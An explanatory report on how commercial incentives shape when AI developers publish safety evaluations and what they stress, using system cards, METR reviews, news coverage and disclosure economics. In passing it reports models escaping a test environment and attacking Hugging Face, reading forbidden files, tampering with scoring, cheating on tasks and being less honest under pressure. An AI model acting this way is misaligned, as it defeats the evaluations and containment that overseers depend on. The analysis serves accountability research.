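# How commercial incentives shape when AI safety evaluations are published and what they emphasise

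## Who publishes safety evaluations and what they stand to gain or lose

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something seriously harmful, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computers without being asked. The companies that build the most capable models run most of these tests themselves and publish the results, usually on the day the model goes on sale. A few outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, also test models, mostly using access that the companies grant. Governments, customers and researchers get much of what they know about a new model's dangers from these publications. But the company selling the model chooses the launch date and writes most of the text, so its commercial interests can affect when results come out, which true results come first, how they are worded and what they are compared with.

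### One release, from snapshot to system card

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser limits in areas like biology and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for the pair the same day. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. This one is more than 200 pages long and detailed enough for readers to follow the process.

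Anthropic starts testing the model before training ends, using saved copies called snapshots. It tests several, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and staff decide which version each test uses. Most published results come from the final snapshot, but the experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only one, because refusals would have lowered the scores. If anything, that choice makes the model look more dangerous.

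Staff also decide which tests to run. Anthropic skipped its automated AI-research tasks for Mythos 5.1 on the grounds that recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. For a model that doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic may leave out more laborious work, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Someone also has to interpret the scores. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher danger tier for manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished) and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but this interpretation is also the least damaging to the company, and an outsider can't easily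 tell how much that influenced the decision.

METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI models work on their own, did the outside testing. It assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed researchers up. On one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, METR saw results consistent with "an above-trend increase in specific capabilities". METR (2026) disclosed on its site that it drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

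Anthropic says that outside testers' findings inform its risk judgements and its decision to launch. The launch date then determines when the public can read those findings. For example, METR (2026) dated its observations on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to 23 September, but they came out 47 days later, on 9 November, the day of the launch announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then METR had finished a newer assessment based on much more internal information, and it had to refer readers to that assessment for its broader view.

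Companies also choose what goes in the summary. In the summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to speed up internal AI research was "in line with current trends", and that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". This is accurate on the main point, since METR also doubted that the model could automate research. But METR's above-trend remark appears only about 40 pages later, as does its footnote explaining that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Someone who reads only the summary could easily believe that an outside body had checked the company's conclusion.

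The same summary includes findings that a pure sales document would leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that an outside tester had caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. It also said the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

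### The kinds of publication

The company writes and approves the system card and publishes it with the model. Even the passages by outside testers appear in a document that the company controls.

A risk report is a company's written argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic publishes these at intervals rather than with every launch. Its August 2026 report covered all its models as of 15 July, and the public version omits many of the figures on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic also writes and approves these reports itself, though it sometimes invites a review. METR (2026) received two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or makers, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. In its executive summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but disputed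 some of the reasoning. Two months later, METR (2026) was blunter about the automated-research section of another Anthropic report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Third-party evaluators write their own reports, but the developer usually sees them first. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, three were produced without any company involvement, and all three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator needs the company's permission to test a closed model that isn't on sale yet.

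The company involved in an incident usually writes the first report of it, and does not have to time it to a product launch. In summer 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this at Black Hat, a security conference, according to the technology news site TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced new security measures and, at the same time, a pause in training that had already ended.

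### The promises behind the launch-day report

No law required developers to publish safety reports when the practice began. The expectation that a report should accompany a new model rests largely on voluntary promises, which *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes. At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading developers promised to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. The reports were to cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They were also to cover dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

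A G7 code of conduct repeated the idea in October 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised "public transparency" about how they carry out safety evaluations, and promised to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing risk. The Seoul text makes an exception where openness would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies were still to share such details with their home governments.

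This wording has two gaps that matter for what followed. The company itself judges what is responsible to disclose and what is commercially sensitive. The promises also tie a report to a release without setting a deadline, so a company that publishes weeks after launch can argue that it has kept its word, while its critics argue that a report unavailable at launch has missed its purpose.

### What each party has at stake

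Good safety results help to sell a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) opens with a running cost 40% below that of the previous Opus model, and its next paragraph mentions testing by METR and the best result so far on the company's main alignment test. Bad results cost money, partly because they lead to safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters on Fable 5.1 would keep blocking some harmless requests, which paying customers notice.

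A bad enough evaluation result can delay a product. Each large developer publishes a safety framework that states which test results require which safeguards. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. People who interpret borderline scores at these companies know that their judgment may change a launch date.

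Investors add to what a company can gain or lose from publishing safety evaluations. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, with annualised revenue above $40 billion by TNW's account. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said co-founder Greg Brockman hoped to overtake Anthropic among business customers. A company has an obvious reason to publish good news before a listing, but shareholders can sue over false reassurance. Regulators also push companies to disclose, for instance through California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI. Employees can leave and speak publicly. Jan Leike, who ran a safety team at OpenAI until 2024 and then joined Anthropic, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products.

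Evaluators depend mainly on access and reputation. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free model use from the companies and asks the public for donations. The worry is that an evaluator will go easy on a company to get invited back. METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because after the harsh review in May 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to at least three more models before the middle of November. But that is only one evaluator and one company, and an outsider would never hear about a criticism that an evaluator decided not to write down. Going easy is also risky, because an evaluator that vouches for a model which then does serious damage loses the credibility that made it worth giving access to.

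### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The reported date was weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and before the planned listing. TNW repeated the story and added that OpenAI called the change streamlining.

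An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW added the denial to its article and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

TNW and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on AI that improves itself. The two accounts differ on whether these changes amount to disbanding the Preparedness team. TNW complained that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. If OpenAI's description is right, one executive still does, which answers part of the complaint but doesn't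 restore a separate group whose main job was to make safety decisions.

TNW also gave the case for the new arrangement. A central risk team's warnings can go unread, and moving the assessors next to the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. The slowdown over hacking ability came after the reported break-up, so somebody at OpenAI could still stop a model. However, TNW counted Preparedness as the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the seven members of another group had moved to other teams.

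### Incentive, intent and evidence

An incentive to say something doesn't establish that someone said it for that reason. Anthropic benefits if readers take METR's findings as confirmation of its own verdict, but the person who wrote "consistent with this assessment" may simply have thought the phrase was accurate.

Evidence that an incentive changed a publication comes in three grades, the first of which is a party's own admission. METR said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that pre-publication review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. Such an admission is good evidence of who held which power, but weaker evidence of whether that power had any effect, because an evaluator may soften a draft before anyone reviews it.

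The second grade of evidence is a pattern across cases. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 release, Anthropic again called external findings "consistent with this determination" in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) again stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. Two cases make a weak pattern, and even a longer one could have another cause, such as a template that staff copy from one card to the next.

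The third grade of evidence is a comparison in which only the incentive changed. Ideally, the same evaluator would test the same model twice, once with the company allowed to edit the report and once without, so that any difference between the two reports would come from that permission. Only this grade can separate an incentive's effect from everything else happening at a launch, and it is by far the hardest to get.

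The Preparedness dispute falls short of all three as evidence about publications. OpenAI acknowledges how it now divides the work, but it has not said that the listing influenced any safety finding. The repeated reorganisations show a pattern in how the company arranges its staff, but they don't establish one in what it publishes. That leaves a motive and a suggestive order of events, and TNW itself wrote that the sequence does not prove a connection.

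## When a company gains by staying silent

A company with a bad test result has an obvious reason to keep quiet about it, but two economics papers from 1981 showed that silence can backfire. If customers know that a seller has information about its product, and can check whatever the seller publishes, they should treat silence as bad news. Every seller except the worst then does better by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't work reliably for AI safety evaluations; if it did, nobody would need to make companies publish them. But from the ways it fails, we can predict fairly specifically who stays silent and for how long.

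### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty.

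The same reasoning applies to safety results. Suppose each company's AI model has a safety score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), every score is equally likely, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If every company stayed silent, customers would expect 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so companies above 0.25 publish too, and the average of the rest drops to 0.125. This continues until the only companies still silent are those at 0, which gain nothing by publishing.

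This works only under several conditions. Companies must be unable to lie, which in practice means someone can check what they publish. Publishing and checking must cost almost nothing. Buyers must know the company has a result and think through why it might be silent. Grossman also assumed that buyers are identical, so they all agree on which products are better. Buyers need no past experience with the company, since they only have to think about its incentives.

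The requirement that somebody can check a claim is stricter than it sounds. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but nobody can easily verify the claim in Grossman's example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Safety reports contain both sorts of claim. An outsider with access could rerun a benchmark and compare the scores, but the claim that "the risk is low" is much closer to the doctor's.

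Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made the same argument for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable. Milgrom stated that this version requires the buyer to detect withholding, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

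Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that no unreported fact is better than the worst reported one. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and puts the three best in its summary. On average, the top three score about 0.82 and the other seven about 0.36. A reader who knows there were ten tests can correct for this, but one who thinks there were three will badly overrate the AI model, even though every number in the summary is true. Milgrom suggested studying buyers who don't know how many facts the seller has, but did not do so himself.

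Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure is free. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" because it fails once disclosure costs something. He also thought such a law could help when buyers don't know what to ask, but worried that a broad duty to disclose would lead sellers to bury the important facts under irrelevant ones.

### When publishing is costly

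In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure has no downside for a company. The downside might be the work of preparing a report, but more often the worry is that rivals will learn something useful from it.

Suppose publishing costs a company 0.1 on the scale used above. Let t be the score at which a company does equally well whether or not it publishes. If it publishes, it gets t − 0.1. If it stays silent, customers value it at t/2, the average for companies between 0 and t. Setting t − 0.1 equal to t/2 gives t = 0.2, so the worst fifth of companies stay silent. If the cost doubles, so does the share that stays silent. These companies gain from silence even when customers understand all of this perfectly. A company at 0.15, for example, gets 0.1 by staying silent but only 0.05 by publishing.

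*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's results as showing that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold for publishing, while more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Many safety tests are imprecise, which is a reason to expect companies to stay silent about them more often than about, say, running costs.

The cost may also fall over time, which would lower the threshold. Zhu, in slides on the 1983 paper, suggests that this could connect the theory to late reporting. If the cost in the example drops from 0.1 to 0.05 some months after launch, the threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and companies with scores between 0.1 and 0.2 now publish. Late reports should therefore contain worse results than prompt ones, even if no company has lied or broken a promise.

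### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Companies also stay silent for reasons other than cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. He argued that investors often can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. Some silent firms have nothing to report, so investors would be wrong to assume the worst about all of them. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that sellers with sufficiently bad information can then hide among those who have none.

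An example shows how much hiding this allows. Scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing is free. Three in four companies have run a safety test and know their score. The rest haven't run it and can't prove that they haven't. Companies that score at least some threshold t publish their results, and those that score lower stay silent.

Two groups are now silent:

- companies with no result, which make up 1/4 of all companies and average 1/2
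- companies hiding a score below t, which make up 3t/4 of all companies and average t/2

Customers can't tell them apart, so they value any silent company at the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

(1/4 × 1/2 + 3t/4 × t/2) ÷ (1/4 + 3t/4)

A company whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, which gets it t, and silence, which gets it this average. Setting the two equal and multiplying through by 8 × (1/4 + 3t/4) gives:

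1 + 3t² = 2t + 6t²

3t² + 2t − 1 = 0

(3t − 1)(t + 1) = 0

Since t can't be negative, t = 1/3. Three quarters of all companies have a result and a third of those hide it, so a quarter of all companies are hiding bad results. The other half of the silent companies have no result. AI models from companies with no result average 1/2 and those with hidden results average 1/6, so customers estimate 1/3 for a
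 silent company's model.

The customers in this example judge silent companies correctly on average but misjudge nearly every individual one. This hurts the untested companies, because customers undervalue them by exactly as much as they overvalue the companies that hide their results.

Making tests more common only partly stops companies from hiding bad scores. If u is the share of companies without a result, the score below which a tested company stays silent is t = √u ÷ (1 + √u). When only one company in a hundred is untested, this threshold is still 1/11, and 9% of all companies hide a bad score. Unravelling becomes complete only as u approaches zero.

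A company also gains by testing in private. In the main example, a company with a result gets 5/9 on average, because it can publish a good score and conceal a bad one, while a company without a result gets 1/3. On these assumptions, companies should want to run many tests and decide afterwards which ones to mention. Ratings shopping, in which a company collects verdicts from several outside judges and publishes the most favourable, relies on the same freedom to conceal bad results.

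A legal duty to publish weakens the incentive to stay silent but does not remove it. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh the benefit of silence against the penalty for being caught. Suppose the expected penalty for hiding a result is 0.1. The threshold in the example falls from 0.33 to about 0.24, and the share of all companies hiding bad news falls from 25% to about 18%. The expected penalty would have to reach 0.5 to make every company publish, because as fewer companies hide results, a larger share of the silent ones have nothing to hide. Customers then think better of silent companies, which makes silence more attractive to those still hiding something.

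### When readers are not suspicious enough

Verrecchia's and Dye's accounts both assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player, the receiver, or stayed silent. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth.

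This experiment has the same structure as Grossman's apple box, with smaller numbers. Receivers know that the sender has seen the number and can show it at no cost, so they should infer that a withheld number is 1, the lowest possible. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They withheld more often if they expected receivers to guess high when no number was shown, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback comparing their guesses with the true numbers.

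The receivers' mistake and the senders' silence reinforce each other. If receivers guess above 2 when they see a blank, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent equally often, the right guess after a blank is 1.5, and any higher guess benefits them. The experiment is good evidence that free, checkable disclosure can fail even when everyone knows that the sender has something to disclose, but it is weaker evidence about how often that happens in markets, where some readers are professionals with a lot at stake.

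Companies can hide many bad results when some customers are inattentive. Suppose every company has a result and publishing is free, but half of customers read nothing into a company's silence and expect the average score of 0.5. The other half correctly expect t/2. A company at the threshold t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t = ½ × ½ + ½ × t/2, which gives t = 1/3. This is the same threshold as in Dye's case, but here a third of all companies are hiding bad news, since all of them have a result. Proof that a test took place would expose the companies hiding results in Dye's case, but it wouldn't help here, because everyone already knows about the tests and half the customers don't act on that knowledge.

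### Choosing the test

A company can also influence readers by choosing what to measure and how, before it has any results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but can choose what kind of investigation to run. The paper's numerical example applies directly to AI models.

Suppose 30% of AI models are safe, and a reader, such as a regulator or a large customer, approves a model when the chance that it's safe is at least 50%. With no test, the reader approves nothing. With a perfect test, the reader approves the 30% that are safe. The company's best choice is a lenient test that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Unsafe models that pass then make up 70% × 3/7 = 30% of all models, the same share as safe models. A reader who sees a pass correctly works out that the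 chance of safety is exactly 50%, and approves. The reader therefore approves 60% of models, half of which are unsafe.

The reader knows how the test works and that the company picked it for its own benefit, and approving is still reasonable under the reader's own rule. But the test doesn't make the reader right more often. Rejecting everything without the test would be right 70% of the time. With the test, the reader is right in all of the 40% of cases that fail and in half of the 60% that pass, which is also 70% in total.

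The reader's standard determines how lenient the test can be. If the reader insisted on 90% confidence that a model is safe, the company would have to use a test that passes only 1 in 21 unsafe models, and approvals would fall to a third of all models. The example also assumes that the reader knows how often unsafe models pass. A reader who believes that 1 in 7 pass, when 3 in 7 do, will be 75% confident in a model that passes, when the correct figure is 50%.

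Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the company can't distort or conceal the result once the test is done. They argue that this is realistic in some fields. Major medical journals, for example, accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. They also cite tobacco companies, which commission outside studies whose existence is public and whose results are hard to suppress. Their analysis can also hold under a weaker assumption. If readers know which test the company chose and can check anything it publishes, they will treat a missing result as a failure, so the outcome is the same as if the company had to publish. This is another case of unravelling, and it depends on outsiders knowing about the test in advance.

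*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* looks at a case in between, where a nominally independent body sometimes releases whatever message its political master wants and nobody outside can tell when. In the safety example, a company that can dictate a pass in one report out of five can still win approval for 60% of models, if the test behind the other four reports is stricter and passes only 2/7 of unsafe models. But if the company can dictate more than three reports in seven, a pass no longer persuades anyone, even if the real test is perfect. A company that wants readers to believe its evaluator therefore has some reason to give up control over the evaluator's reports.

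### Why bad news may come in clusters

Dye's argument also applies to when a company publishes, because outsiders may not know when it got its result or whether it has one. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous information flows and the clustering of announcements*, studied a firm that can wait while other news arrives. They found that bad news about the market can trigger an immediate release by firms that were withholding results, while good news slows releases.

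Outside news can change whether a company gains by staying silent. If a company has an unpublished score of 0.3 and customers value silent companies at 0.33, it gains by not publishing. When a rival then reports something alarming, customers lower their estimate for every AI model they know little about, and now value silent companies at 0.25. The company's score of 0.3 is higher than that, so it publishes. If the rival had reported something reassuring, customers would have valued silent companies more highly, and the company would have kept waiting.

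The company's announcement is still bad news by ordinary standards, so outsiders see one bad announcement following another. Acharya and colleagues point to a similar asymmetry in corporate earnings warnings, which bunch together within an industry when conditions are poor, while good news produces no such bunching. In their theory, this happens only if firms had the chance to publish before the outside news came. One explanation is that firms with good results will already have published, so those still silent either have no result or have one they would rather not show.

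### How well the theories fit AI safety reports

Dye's explanation for silence is that outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. How well this fits AI developers depends a lot on whether they withhold a whole report or one result inside it. It is well known that the largest developers test their models for help with weapons and hacking before launch, and several have promised to publish reports. The explanation therefore has little force when a whole system card is late or missing. Simple unravelling, in which companies disclose because readers assume the worst of silence, predicts that this should hardly ever happen. Since it does happen, either publishing harms the company or too few readers punish the silence.

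Individual results are different because no outsider has a list of every test a company has run. Anthropic said it had skipped its automated AI-research tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1, but if a company ran a test and didn't mention it, readers usually couldn't tell. Dye's theory fits this situation well and predicts long reports that omit bad results. The natural remedy would be for companies to publish their list of planned tests beforehand, much as medical trials do.

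Disclosure costs can also explain silence, but probably not in the form Verrecchia gave them, where the cost is the same for every firm. A detailed account of how an AI model breaks into computers is more useful to attackers when the model is better at it, so the disclosure cost rises as the result gets more alarming. A company with an alarming result then has a decent reason to say less, which the Seoul commitments recognise, as well as a selfish one, and an outsider can't tell the two apart by looking at what it left out.

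The assumption that readers can check results fits AI evaluations poorly. Outsiders can test a public model after launch, but many published scores come from snapshots or "helpful-only" versions that they can't get. Readers also get little feedback. Someone who buys a box of apples soon finds out how many it holds, but a reader who wrongly accepts a claim of low catastrophic risk may not learn of the mistake for years. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that people stay too trusting when feedback is scarce. However, AI companies may have a reason to disclose that Grossman left out, because he assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again. These companies release new models every few months, and a reputation for hiding results could hurt the next one.

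Some AI companies have safety frameworks that can force extra safeguards or a delay after a bad result, even if no outsider sees the score. Dye's theory doesn't fit these companies, because it also assumes that a bad result is harmless until somebody publishes it. For the most dangerous abilities, they may therefore lose by testing in private, and might prefer to run a weak test or none at all.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example suggests that companies will run tests only as demanding as readers require. Anthropic's use of a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for most of its biological-weapons testing is partly at odds with this. That could reflect sincere caution, or readers who demand a lot of evidence on biological weapons in particular. The example also allows only a pass or a fail, whereas real reports can call a result "inconclusive", which lets a company publish an awkward score without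 accepting what it implies.

Another problem with all of these theories is that they rank results from bad to good. A model's strong hacking ability worries a regulator but may attract a customer who wants to test its own defences. When readers disagree about which results are good, there is no single worst result for them to infer from a company's silence, and the company may gain by publishing a result that looks damaging.

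The clustering theory is the easiest of these to connect with recent events, because several companies disclosed incidents involving their AI models in the summer of 2026. But it is easy to read too much into that timing. Companies that use similar tests may have similar accidents at about the same time, and one company's disclosure may prompt others to search their own records. The theory requires that a company already knew about its incident and was waiting to disclose it, so the useful evidence would be when each company found out.

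## How launch dates limit testing

How soon a company learns that its model is dangerous depends partly on how long it spends testing. If the company has already set a launch date, testing has to fit between the day a usable version of the model is ready and that date, so any delay in training leaves less time for testing. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* describes an extreme case from 2024, in which OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to a launch party for its model GPT-4o before the safety team had run its tests.

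Short testing and late reporting are separate problems. Testing can be thorough but still unreported when the model goes on sale, as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A report can also come out on launch day but contain little because nobody had time to find much. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. If the report has to appear at launch, writing it and waiting for the company's review take days away from testing.

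### What testers drop when time is short

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. These evaluators rely instead on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which mostly catch obvious problems.

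A fixed launch date leaves testers less time for elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. This can involve rewriting the instructions, giving the model better tools, or fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on the dangerous task. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure might only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Short tests therefore mostly make a model look safer than it is. They can also make it look more dangerous, because testers may not have time to re-run a suspicious result before raising an alarm.

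Evaluators can gain time by starting on an early snapshot of the model, or checkpoint, but the company may change the model while they are testing it. This happened to METR in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. It collected its results for the final version after the bug warning, so it had two days of the two-week evaluation to test without the suspected bug before sending the preliminary report.

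METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, and its other evidence supported this. But it checked only 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it didn't manage an exact comparison between its own agent software and the alternatives. METR attributed the lack of an exact comparison partly to infrastructure and didn't attribute either limitation to the schedule, so the launch date is only a possible cause.

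### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The best-known complaint about short testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. They said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. Five days after the article appeared, the company released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

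Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One person told the newspaper that they found dangerous capabilities two months into that period, so a one-week window would have closed weeks before the discovery.

A rough calculation shows how little a clean result from that week would have been worth. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a dangerous ability every day and need two months on average. They would find it within a week about 11% of the time, within two months 63% of the time, and within six months 95% of the time. Now take a reader who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model has such an ability. If a week of testing finds nothing, that chance falls only to

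(0.30 × 0.89) ÷ (0.30 × 0.89 + 0.70) ≈ 28%

Two months without a finding would lower it to 14%, and six months to 2%.

These figures depend on one anonymous recollection about one model, and GPT-4's testers may have spent much of the two months inventing tests that later testers already had. But the general point would hold with different numbers. In the terms of Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a short test is lenient and lets many unsafe models pass. Readers can allow for this only if they know how long the test lasted.

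### When faster testing is good enough

OpenAI replied that automating some tests had let it spend less time on them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI thus more or less accepted that testing had become shorter, but disputed that this mattered.

A close launch date doesn't limit every test. If testers already have the tasks, a program to mark the answers and enough machines to run everything at once, an afternoon can give the same result as a month. The result might even be better, because testers can repeat automated runs more often. If automation made testers nine times faster at everything, a week of testing would achieve about as much as the two months spent on GPT-4.

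Automation doesn't speed up every part of testing. Suppose GPT-4's testers spent 40 of their first 60 days running tests and the other 20 working out what to look for and interpreting odd results. Even if automation cut the 40 days to nothing, the other 20 would remain. Uplift trials also take as long as their human participants need.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a small example of how automated checks can still need human review. An AI monitor did most of the reading and flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Staff read the flagged runs and decided that only 14 were real cases, so relying on the monitor alone would have wrongly counted the other 13 as cheating. Counting the 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that it completes half the time, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours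 45 minutes.

By June 2026, judgments about how to score cheating mattered far more. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and running the same tasks faster would not have settled which one to believe.

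OpenAI's defence is therefore convincing for repeat tests of known dangers but weak for new kinds of danger, for which somebody must first think of a test. It also doesn't cover tests that the company left out. OpenAI had committed to testing how dangerous its models could become when fine-tuned for misuse. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites the Financial Times' finding that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for a newer model. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

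OpenAI used the method again in August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that the company fine-tuned its new open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to maximise their biological and hacking abilities. Outsiders could do the same after release, so OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to check first.

### How much time evaluators have had

OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini that METR's evaluation "spanned 15 days" and used earlier checkpoints. That is longer than the Financial Times' sources described, but they may have been testing other things, or the final version. In that time, METR still found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task that asked it to make a piece of code run faster.

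METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk. But according to OpenAI's summary, outsiders can give only "limited safety assurances" by testing a fully trained model, and stronger assurances may require testing during development and accounting for abilities that testers failed to elicit. More days of testing before launch would have helped with the missed abilities but could not have replaced testing during development.

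Few evaluators say how long they had for testing. The table lists the testing periods reported for several models. The testers include Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

| Model | Tester | Stated time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Up to six months | Windows Central |
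| o3 (2025) | Some staff and outside testers | Less than a week | City AM |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days, on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks, with a change of checkpoint | METR |

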